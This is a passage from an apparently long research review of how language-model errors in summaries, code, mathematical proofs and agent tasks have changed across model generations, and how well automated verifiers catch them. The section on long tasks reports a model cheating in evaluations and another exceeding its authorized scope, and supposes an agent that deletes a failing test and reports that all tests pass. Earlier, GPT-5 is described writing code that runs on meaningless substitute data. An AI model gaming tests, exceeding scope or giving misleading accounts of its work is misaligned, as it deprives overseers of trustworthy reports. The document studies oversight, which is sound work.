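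The researchers named a new type of error, circumstantial inference, in which a summary includes a claim that the conversation makes plausible but never states. In one conversation, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and says he has no time to come home with a video game. The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. About 38% of the language models' errors were of this type, compared with 1% of BART's. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the language models' errors and more than half of BART's.

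The errors changed even within one type. Both BART and the later language models often confused who was who, but BART's mistakes of this kind were nearly all pronouns or nouns that referred to the wrong person or thing, while 58% of the language models' attributed a statement or action to the wrong person.

Part of the rise in circumstantial inference may come from the labeling, since the labels for BART came from earlier studies whose annotators may not have counted a plausible guess as an error. Ferracane and colleagues consider some of these inferences reasonable in casual conversation, but warn that guessing that a patient has diabetes from talk of blood sugar would be more serious.

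ChatGPT's balanced accuracy as a detector fell from 73.0% on summaries from the older systems to 60.3% on those from the language models. QAFactEval, QuestEval and the two SummaC detectors scored at or below chance on both sets (40% to 51%), so their results can't show a decline.

Ferracane and colleagues then tried to improve ChatGPT's results by changing the prompt. In one method, ChatGPT listed unsupported passages and checked each against the conversation. In another, it did this with a separate prompt for each error type, including circumstantial inference. Without worked examples, the separate prompts raised balanced accuracy by 4.1 points on the language models' summaries, to 68.0%, but by only 0.3 points on the older systems'. Describing the current errors to a checker may therefore recover some of its lost accuracy without retraining. But the researchers wrote the descriptions after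 studying these same summaries, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

### Detectors on more recent summaries

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same detectors on AggreFact's newest group and on three datasets of summaries by large language models. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by models from around 2023, and FaithBench contains summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Balanced accuracy, in percent, was as follows when each detector judged the whole summary at once:

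| Detector | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

The smaller detectors did much worse on RAGTruth and TofuEval than on AggreFact, but GPT-4o and the larger MiniCheck did not. MiniCheck was trained on errors that GPT-4 synthesized, yet only the larger version avoided a large drop on both RAGTruth and TofuEval. Training on newly planted errors may therefore help little if the detector is too weak to learn from them, although the two versions may differ in more than size.

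All the detectors did badly on FaithBench, partly because it uses articles on which detectors had often disagreed. GPT-4o was one of the models used to find those articles. The newest models in FaithBench date from 2024, so it can't show how well detectors handle the errors of models released since.

Comparisons between datasets can mislead for other reasons too. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks agree closely on what counts as an error, how people label errors and what kinds of text to include. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that several lightweight detectors scored near chance on one task, largely because the software had cut off the end of long inputs. Giving the detectors more of the text recovered much of their performance.

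Current checkers miss some errors in FaithBench that they can catch when given labeled examples. Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the errors. Its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% without them. Labeled errors from current models clearly helped, but the marked summaries may also have shown o3-mini which passages of the article models tend to get wrong. A developer checking summaries of new articles wouldn't have these marked examples.

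Planted errors can also become harder to detect. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus plant errors in summaries by replacing one short passage. They discarded edits that changed a date or number or replaced something with its opposite, because they considered these trivial. FactCC, by contrast, had been trained partly on number swaps. The best model they tested judged 74% of the summaries correctly, whereas GPT-4 had reached 82% on an earlier benchmark with less subtle edits. More than 20 language models all missed the errors in 60 of the faulty summaries. Most of these summaries contained unsupported information, a wrong inference or a slight shift in meaning.

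## How mistakes in code, mathematics and long tasks have changed since 2023

The data on mistakes in code are more recent than FaithBench, because compilers, tests and other programs can easily label errors in thousands of answers, and researchers have applied the same labels to models released in 2026. Each program detects only certain kinds of error, so the counts leave out many of the mistakes that a critic has to catch.

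### Early lists of code errors

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, classified 333 faulty answers from three early code models, including OpenAI's Codex, into ten patterns. Some were crude, such as syntax errors and references to objects that don't exist, while others took closer reading to notice. For example, when asked to return a program's option flags as a line of text, Codex wrote code that also sorted them, which theprompt hadn't requested. Two reviewers labeled the answers separately and agreed on 258 of the 333 before discussing them. Because reviewers can disagree this often, a difference of a few percentage points between two studies in how common each type of error is may come from the labeling.

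Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, applied one set of types to 5,072 bugs from seven models, with 22 software engineers checking the labels. Their hardest test was a set of 600 programming problems called APPS+. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare as follows, where the last two columns are calculated from the first two:

| Type of error | GPT-3.5, % of problems | GPT-4, % of problems | GPT-3.5, % of errors | GPT-4, % of errors |
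| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 4.7 | 1.2 | 7 | 2 |
| Crash while running | 9.8 | 7.2 | 14 | 15 |
| Misread task or faulty logic | 46.5 | 31.3 | 66 | 65 |
| Hallucination | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4 | 14 |
| Other wrong output | 5.3 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 |
| Ambiguous problem | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 70.1 | 48.5 | 100 | 100 |

The total number of errors fell by almost a third, but misreadings and faulty logic made up about two-thirds of them in both models. The largest change was in hallucinations, which here means plausible-looking code that makes no sense for the task. They became more common on APPS+, but with the same two models they fell from 5.8% of problems to 1.8% on MBPP+, an easier benchmark.

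The difficulty of the task had a clearer effect. Dou and colleagues sorted the misreadings and logic errors of all seven models into finer types. On HumanEval+, a set of short interview-style problems, 54.4% of these errors were missed special cases, such as an empty list. On the harder APPS+, 69.1% were either misunderstandings of the whole problem or failures to turn a correct understanding into working logic. Users tend to give better models harder work, so the mix of errors a critic has to catch may change even if the generator makes the same mistakes on any given task.

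### The decline of crude errors

In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 studies and traced the bugs reported in code from GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. They conclude that low-level bugs decrease as models get stronger, while errors of logic and meaning become more prominent. This conclusion depends on what separate studies happened to report about each model. They warn that the number of bug types recorded for a model depends partly on how much it has been studied, and they found little research on GPT-4o.

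*LibEvoBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence by testing whether models use the right functions for a particular version of a software library. Successive GPT models invented fewer functions and less often chose a real function that was wrong for the task. Invented functions declined faster, so a larger share of the remaining errors involve functions that exist. A checker can catch an invented function by looking it up in the documentation, but it has to know what the code is for to catch a real function that is wrong for the task. Later GPT models made only slightly fewer errors in functions' parameters, and a substantial share of those errors were parameters that belong to a different version of the library.

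Some models in use still make crude errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. Even the larger commercial models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, often left out a variable declaration or a library import. But the newest of these models are well behind current ones, and the models worked without the tools that would normally report such errors. The study also excluded programs that ran but gave the wrong output, for which a developer would most want a critic.

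Part of the apparent move from crude errors to deep ones may come from how researchers count errors. Dou and colleagues gave each answer one broad error type, checking first for syntax errors, then for crashes, then for wrong output. An answer that misread the task and also had a missing bracket counted as a syntax error. Suppose an older model misreads 40 tasks in 100, and ten of those answers also have a syntax error. This method would count only 30 misreadings. If a newer model misreads 36 tasks and makes no syntax errors, the method would count all 36, so misreadings would appear to rise when they had fallen. In that case, the older outputs already contain plenty of misreadings, and a developer could get more use out of an old dataset by labeling every error in each answer.

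### Successive models under one set of rules

Sonar sells SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it and flags violations of several hundred rules. The company has run many models on the same set of about 4,440 Java tasks. It has a commercial interest in finding problems its product can catch, but it applies the same rules to every model, so the figures are useful for comparing generations of models.

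Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, used this setup to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released three months later. The share of tasks for which the model's code passed the tests rose from 72.5% to 77.0%. SonarQube found 423 bugs in the newer model's code and 352 in the older one's, but the newer model wrote 29% more code, so it had slightly fewer bugs per line. The mix of findings barely changed. For each model, about 92% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without making it wrong, and between 5% and 6% were bugs.

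The severity of the bugs changed much more. The share that SonarQube rates as "blocker", its most severe grade, rose from 7.1% to 13.7%, or from about 25 bugs to 58. Sabra and colleagues suggest that better benchmark scores may come with more severe bugs. However, 54 of the newer model's findings at this grade come from a single rule, which flags files or connections that are opened but never closed. Resource errors of this general kind roughly doubled between the two models, which would account for nearly all of the increase in blockers. A fixed rule can catch this familiar mistake, so the higher severity doesn't mean that the errors became subtler.

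Two other types changed in opposite directions. Control-flow mistakes include conditions that are always true and code that can never run. Concurrency bugs arise when parts of a program run at the same time, for example when two of them update one counter and an update is lost. The findings per million lines of code were as follows, with the Sonnet figures calculated from percentages:

| Older and newer model | Control-flow mistakes | Concurrency bugs |
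| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 | about 285, then 170 | about 17, then 110 |
| GPT-5.1 High, GPT-5.2 High | 98, then 22 | 241, then 470 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 165, then 352 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 157, then 131 |

The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures come from Sarkar's *New data on code quality*, and the Opus figures come from Sonar's *Claude Opus 4.7*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only a month after GPT-5.1, but control-flow mistakes fell by more than three-quarters between the two models and concurrency bugs nearly doubled.

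Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, give enough detail to work out what happened between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The pass rate rose from 78.7% to 82.0%. Bugs went from 504 per million lines to 724, which comes to about 354 bugs in the older model's code and 543 in the newer one's. Concurrency bugs account for nearly 150 of the 190 or so extra bugs. All the other bugs together rose by only about 10% per line. Blockers made up a slightly smaller share of the bugs than before (6% against 7%), the reverse of what happened with Claude Sonnet. (The tables are a better guide than the commentary here: the text says that type-safety bugs improved, but the table shows them rising from 34 to 57 per million lines.)

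Concurrency bugs made up 33% of GPT-5.5's bugs and 49% of Sol's. If a critic's detection rate were 40 percentage points lower for concurrency bugs than for all others (a hypothetical gap), this shift would lower its overall detection rate by about six points. The shift between the two Sonnet models would lower it by about three. These are modest losses for one generation, but several shifts in the same direction would add up.

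New types of mistake can also appear within a generation. Sol's code had nearly three times as many security findings per line as GPT-5.5's. Findings of insecure handling of system resources rose from about one in all of GPT-5.5's code to about 45 in Sol's. Injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program through its input, appeared in Sol's results but not in GPT-5.5's. A training set built from GPT-5.5's natural errors on these tasks would have contained almost no examples of either type. A set of planted errors could have included both, since programmers knew about such flaws long before language models existed.

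### Why the changes don't add up to a trend

In Sonar's figures, the mix of errors doesn't move steadily in one direction from each generation to the next, so the age of a dataset may be a poor guide to how well it matches current errors. Among OpenAI's models, concurrency bugs per million lines rose from 241 in GPT-5.1 High to 470 in GPT-5.2 High, fell to about 165 in GPT-5.5 and rose again to 352 in GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is unlikely to be a quirk of one run, because Sonar's earlier *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot* gives 170 for the same model. A critic trained on GPT-5.2's errors might suit GPT-5.6 Sol better than one trained on the more recent GPT-5.5's.

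Newer models don't always do better overall. According to Sonar's *The intelligence paradox*, the pass rate fell from 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 82.4% with Opus 4.6, and findings of all kinds rose from 15.2 to 18.3 per thousand lines. Opus 4.7 had 74 blocker bugs per million lines, down from 83 with Opus 4.6.

Some of the change in the mix of mistakes probably comes from how much a model reasons before it answers. Sarkar ran GPT-5 at four reasoning settings in *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models*. From the lowest setting to the highest, control-flow mistakes fell from 24% of its bugs to 13%, while concurrency bugs rose from 20% to 38%. The mix changed more between these settings of a single model than Sonar found between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sonar ran both of those models at medium effort, so effort can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain part of the drop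 from GPT-5.2 High to GPT-5.5.

Sarkar's explanation is that the model attempts more complex, multi-threaded solutions when it reasons more. A program that does one thing at a time can't have concurrency bugs, so a generator that starts writing threaded code will introduce them even if it handles threads as well as any earlier model. Answers have also become longer. GPT-4o wrote about 210,000 lines for Sonar's tasks, and GPT-5.2 High wrote about 974,000 for roughly the same set. A critic trained on GPT-4o's code would have to find bugs in answers more than four times as long on average, even if the kinds of bugs stayed the same.

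SonarQube doesn't check whether a program does what the user asked, so these counts don't identify misread tasks, the largest group in Dou and colleagues' data. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but not why. Sonar's pass rates show that wrong answers became somewhat rarer, but they don't measure whether the remaining ones became harder to see.

### Code that runs but is wrong

Jamie Twiss, who runs Carrington Labs, a company that builds risk models for lenders, published a small test of this kind of error in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He wrote a short program that used a column missing from its data, gave several OpenAI models the resulting error message and asked for corrected code with no commentary. No code could fix the problem, because the data wasn't there. Over ten tries, GPT-4 generally pointed to the missing column or added a check for it. GPT-5 produced code that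 ran every time, but it did so by using the row number in place of the missing values, so the output would look normal but be meaningless.

This is an anecdote based on one broken program and ten tries per model. The request for code alone also ruled out the best answer, which was to tell the user about the missing column, so a model that follows instructions more closely would do worse on this test. But the test does show how a mistake can become harder to detect as a model gets better at producing code that runs. GPT-4's version of the program stops or reports a problem, while GPT-5's runs without prompting the user to check it.

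Programmers find deep errors harder to diagnose and fix than surface errors. Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who rated syntax errors and other low-level bugs as the easiest. They reported more trouble with misunderstood requests, unstated assumptions and missed special cases. The survey asked for opinions and didn't measure detection rates, so it doesn't show how much harder the deep errors are.

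### Mathematics and machine-checked proof

An arithmetic slip in a mathematical answer is like a syntax error in code, because a program can catch it without understanding the problem. If generators stop making these slips but still choose wrong plans, most of the mistakes that a checker like Hegde's can find will disappear.

In one experiment on formal verification, crude errors almost disappeared with a newer model. The verifier in this field is a program, rather than a language model, that tries to prove mathematically that code meets a written specification. It needs statements of what is true before the code runs, what is true afterwards and what stays true each time a loop repeats. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports how well several models wrote these statements. Syntax errors caused 27% of attempts to fail with GPT-4,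 but only 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. The percentages cover every attempt, including failed repairs.

The remaining failures are harder to classify. The researchers automatically sorted them into cases where the verifier ran out of time, where the statements were possibly wrong, and where the statements were incomplete. They acknowledge that their method may miss some incomplete statements. For a function that should sort a list, for example, a model might state only that the result is in ascending order. That is also true of a function that discards the list and returns an empty one, so a valid proof of the statement wouldn't show that the function sorts anything. To catch the problem, a critic has to notice what the statement leaves out, as with the omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test on psychology papers.

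In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied the errors of models from three families, the strongest being GPT-4, and whether people notice them. The tasks included addition, anagrams and science questions. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more training to follow instructions more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer, and people checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions. At every level of difficulty, including the easiest, the models made some errors and people couldn't be relied on to catch them.

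An evasive answer is useless to the person asking, but it's easy to recognize. When a model gives wrong answers instead of evasive ones, a checker's job gets harder, even if the model knows more. These results are now two years and several model generations old, so they are best read as a description of how models changed up to GPT-4.

### Failures in long tasks

The errors described so far are in programs, proofs or answers that the model wrote. A model that works for hours as an agent, running commands and editing files, can also make mistakes in the actions it takes. Gao and colleagues found too few studies of coding agents to tell whether the agents' bugs differ systematically from those of older tools. But one study in their review reported that an Amazon agent for updating old software sometimes made changes that looked correct and had unintended consequences.

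Recent models have failed in ways that the 2024 lists don't include. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's evaluations. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

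Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. Its closing message, that all tests now pass, is true. A critic that sees only this message and the finished program may find nothing wrong with either. To catch the failure, it needs a record of what the agent did and what the developer had allowed. A dataset of single questions and answers contains neither, so giving its old examples more weight wouldn't help. This is the clearest case in which a critic needs new data, and the need comes as much from the move to long tasks as from the models getting better.

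### Errors in the answer key

As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes are really mistakes in the test. Suppose that an answer key is wrong on 1% of questions, that its errors are unrelated to the model's, and that a model's wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. For 10,000 questions, the results are:

| | Model wrong on 30% | Model wrong on 2% | Model wrong on 0.5% |
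| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real errors | 3,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 70 | 98 | about 100 |
| Share of apparent errors due to the key | 2% | 33% | 67% |

With the weakest model, a researcher could safely ignore errors in the answer key. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, those errors account for a third of the answers marked wrong. A researcher sorting these answers by type of mistake would find no slip in that third and might well classify them as subtle reasoning errors. The researcher would then report that mistakes had become subtler as the model improved, even if the real ones hadn't changed.

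Right answers wrongly marked as errors can also make a critic seem to decline. A perfect critic, which flags every real error and nothing else, would appear to catch 98% of the weakest model's errors and 67% of the middle model's. The problem is worse in training, because a third of the middle model's apparent errors are right answers, and a developer who uses them as examples will teach the critic to find fault with right answers.

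In practice, keys can be wrong much more often than 1% of the time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each scored by running tests on the model's solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how OpenAI chose them, the rate is probably lower in the other 362. But a developer looking for a strong model's natural errors would start with the problems it fails, where the flawed tests are concentrated.

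## Experiments that hold the verifier fixed and vary the generator

Researchers can measure how hard mistakes are to catch, which a count of mistakes doesn't show, by keeping the verifier the same and giving it answers from weaker and stronger generators. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al.) did this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. It used each of the 15 models as both generator and verifier, for 225 pairings.

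The test set contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each generator answered every question 64 times. A verifier then read the question and a single answer, but not the answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before judging the answer correct or incorrect.

### Comparing errors on the same problems

A weak model gets both easy and hard problems wrong, while a strong model's mistakes come mostly from hard ones. If a verifier caught fewer of the strong model's mistakes, the cause might be the difficulty of the problems rather than the mistakes themselves. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated detection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, so that each contributed the same number of errors from the same problems, and averaged the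 results of eight such draws.

The matching is imperfect because a weak model may fail a given problem on 60 of its 64 attempts and a strong model on only two. In that case, the test compares the weak model's usual answer with an error the strong model rarely makes.

Mistakes in the answer key could also distort the comparison. Problems with a wrong key are likely to stay in the test because even right answers to them are counted as errors. A good verifier will accept those right answers and be scored as wrong. Zhou and colleagues used several matching programs and two language models to recognize right answers in unusual notation, but that doesn't help when the key itself is wrong.

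### How far detection fell

In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to explain a drop this large. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer that the key marked wrong, three-quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would have to be right to lower the rejection rate from 68% to 17%.

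The verifiers also accepted slightly more of the stronger generators' right answers. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of right answers from any generator, and the share approached 100% for the strongest. So part of the change is that verifiers accept more of a strong model's answers, right or wrong. But accepting more right answers doesn't make up for the missed errors. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted all of Qwen3-32B's right answers, its balanced accuracy on that model would be only 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

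Detection fell in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers. In mathematics, it also fell with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and with two other prompts, one of which had the verifier solve the problem before judging the answer.

The appendices report the same test with two reasoning models as verifiers, versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that think at length before giving a verdict. They too caught fewer of the stronger generators' errors. Unlike the ordinary verifiers, whose detection rate had no consistent relation to problem difficulty, they caught more errors on easier problems. Matching the problems therefore matters more with reasoning verifiers, because an unmatched comparison would exaggerate the effect of a stronger generator.

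One likely reason is that stronger generators' wrong answers contain fewer surface errors. Zhou and colleagues measured this decline by having GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing conclusions. GPT-4.1-mini may miss more of these errors in stronger models' answers, so the true decline may be smaller than measured.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes get an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that an even sum was certain. The right answer is 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this solution. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution contradicts the mistake.

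The errors and the writing around them change together in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the verifiers were missing subtler mistakes or accepting solutions because they were more orderly. If orderly writing is the problem, a developer might be able to train a critic to catch errors despite it by inserting familiar errors into a newer model's solutions. If the mistakes are subtler, the developer needs new kinds of planted error or a stronger critic.

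A verifier that misses more errors is also less useful as a filter. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Filtering helped weak and medium-strength generators most, because GPT-4o let through more of the strongest generators' errors.

### Frontier models checking one another's proofs

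The generators in that study were well behind the best models of the time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used three leading models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote solutions to 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof and not just a final answer. The researchers removed unsuitable solutions, leaving 200 with 1,860 steps in total.

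Mathematical experts then labeled every step as correct or incorrect. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The experts marked 780 steps wrong, and only 42 of the solutions were correct throughout. Because people judged each step, an error in an answer key could not cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

The researchers tested 29 checkers on these solutions. Five of the general-purpose models performed as follows, with the counts in the last two columns calculated from the published percentages:

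| Verifier | Wrong steps marked wrong | Correct steps accepted | Flawed solutions flagged, of 158 | First wrong step identified, of 158 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 88% | 143 | 81 |
| o3 | 62% | 95% | 120 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 98% | 93 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 98% | 32 | 10 |

The last column measures the task closest to a critic's job. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 93 of the flawed solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 38 of them. In the other 55, it accepted that step or objected to an earlier, correct one.

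The percentages for single steps need careful interpretation because the experts also marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The 780 wrong steps therefore represent far fewer separate mistakes, and a verifier that notices one early error can mark every step that follows from it as wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three verifiers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 itself. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest generator, with only four fully correct solutions out of 72. Pandit and colleagues note that this matches the earlier finding about weak generators. However, they didn't restrict the comparison to problems that all three models got wrong, so Claude Sonnet 4's errors include some on problems that the other models solved.

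Of the other two generators, GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch. A generator's overall score therefore doesn't fully determine how hard its errors are for a critic to detect, and a developer can't assume that every improvement in the score will make them harder to catch.

Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the verifier, an open model called Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and the same verifier accepted that too. To find such a gap, a verifier has to work out what a complete proof would need, because checking each written line for a false statement won't reveal it.

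### Whether verifiers share the generator's blind spots

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may have learned from similar data. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the verifier may accept the generator's wrong answers because it would have given them itself. A model from another developer might easily reject those answers.

This could happen because verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. Zhou and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's working. In one case, it calculated a probability of 1/5 and therefore rejected the correct answer of 1/3. A verifier that works this way will also accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the generator.

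On hard reasoning questions, this habit can make a verifier do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong answers, because there are only two wrong options and the generator's matches its own about half the time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

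Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested directly whether models are lenient toward their own errors. They used six small open models that can read images, and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, and then every model judged all 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts.

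Jin and colleagues found that all six verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', after adjusting for how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how easy each generator's wrong answers are to accept. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma. If a verifier would have a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from another model, these ratios imply a chance of about 70% for Lingshu-7B and 90% for MedGemma when the answer is its own.

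A model might prefer anything it wrote, so a second test compared right and wrong answers. On average, the verifiers' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong, but only three of the six verifiers showed a clear difference. MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio, favored its own right answers by 14 points and its own wrong ones by 13.

MedGemma's pattern is what one would expect if it verifies answers by solving the question again. It would then tend to reach its original answer, right or wrong, and accept it. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer from the model and asked it to start afresh, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. They don't claim to have established the mechanism, though, and say answer style may also contribute.

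Shared mistakes can extend beyond a single model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually choose the same option on 90% of the questions, their similarity is 0.46. A score of 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1. The full measure uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its final choice.

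Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama-3.1-70B had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). After adjusting for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

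They also report that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This would lower detection rates even if each error were no subtler than before, and it would affect critics from other developers too. A critic built on a newer base model could then be stronger overall but worse at catching the errors it shares with the new generator.

Models can make similar mistakes without sharing a blind spot, though. As models improve, their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong answer, which several models choose independently. Errors in the answer key also make correct answers look like shared mistakes. If the key were wrong on 5% of questions, two perfect models would each appear to be 95% accurate, and their similarity would be 1 because they would agree on every question.

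Shared mistakes probably explain only part of the fall in detection that Zhou and colleagues found. There is no obvious reason for a weak verifier to share more mistakes with a strong generator than with a weak one, yet detection fell for nearly all the verifiers, weak and strong. GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model in the study, also caught far fewer errors as the generators got stronger. The 17% figure may still overstate how badly a verifier from another developer would do, because concurrent research cited in the paper found that verifiers work especially well on answers from a different family of models.

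The frontier models' results also suggest that harder errors are the main cause. GPT-5 had more trouble detecting Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes than its own, so Gemini's mistakes were probably harder for any verifier to detect. Gemini also had the most trouble with its own mistakes, but their difficulty could explain that without a blind spot. Gemini did show some bias toward its own correct steps, accepting 92.9% of them and 85.1% of GPT-5's.

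A developer may be able to reduce the effect of shared mistakes without new training data. Jin and colleagues had the same model answer the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differed, the model wrote a narrow question about the image to decide between them. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its observation determined the verdict. Balanced accuracy averaged 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for the best alternative. That is still poor, and the method depends on the second answer differing from the first.

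### Whether stronger verifiers keep up

A developer that replaces its generator can also build the critic on a newer model. An experiment with a fixed verifier leaves out this improvement, so it may exaggerate the problem. If each new base model made critics better at finding every kind of error, an old set of training examples might still be good enough to teach the task.

The results from Zhou and colleagues partly support this objection. Across all the problems together, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, which the generators solved on 40% to 50% of attempts.

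On hard problems, which the generators solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, stronger verifiers did little better than weaker ones. In mathematics, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65%, and in the other subjects it hardly changed. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers.

A model that can solve a problem may still miss another model's mistake on it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank as the generators got stronger. On the strongest generator's answers to reasoning questions, both verifiers caught fewer than half of the errors, and GPT-4o caught fewer than Qwen2.5-7B.

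The leveling off on hard problems may not apply to later models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it occurred because even their best verifiers couldn't solve those problems reliably, and that verification improves only after a model passes some minimum level of ability. Pandit and colleagues' results fit this suggestion. On the same olympiad solutions, GPT-4.1 caught 14% of the wrong steps and GPT-5 caught 79%. GPT-5 still accepted 94% of the correct steps, so it wasn't just flagging more of everything. A critic built on GPT-5 would therefore start out far better at checking solutions than one built on GPT-4.1, whatever errors its developer trained it on.

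Much of that gain probably comes from reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same month, but o3, a reasoning model, caught 62% of the wrong steps. More reasoning also helped within a single model. Pandit and colleagues scored gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, by the harmonic mean of its rates of catching wrong steps and accepting correct ones. The score rose from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. Majority voting over many quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no comparable gain.

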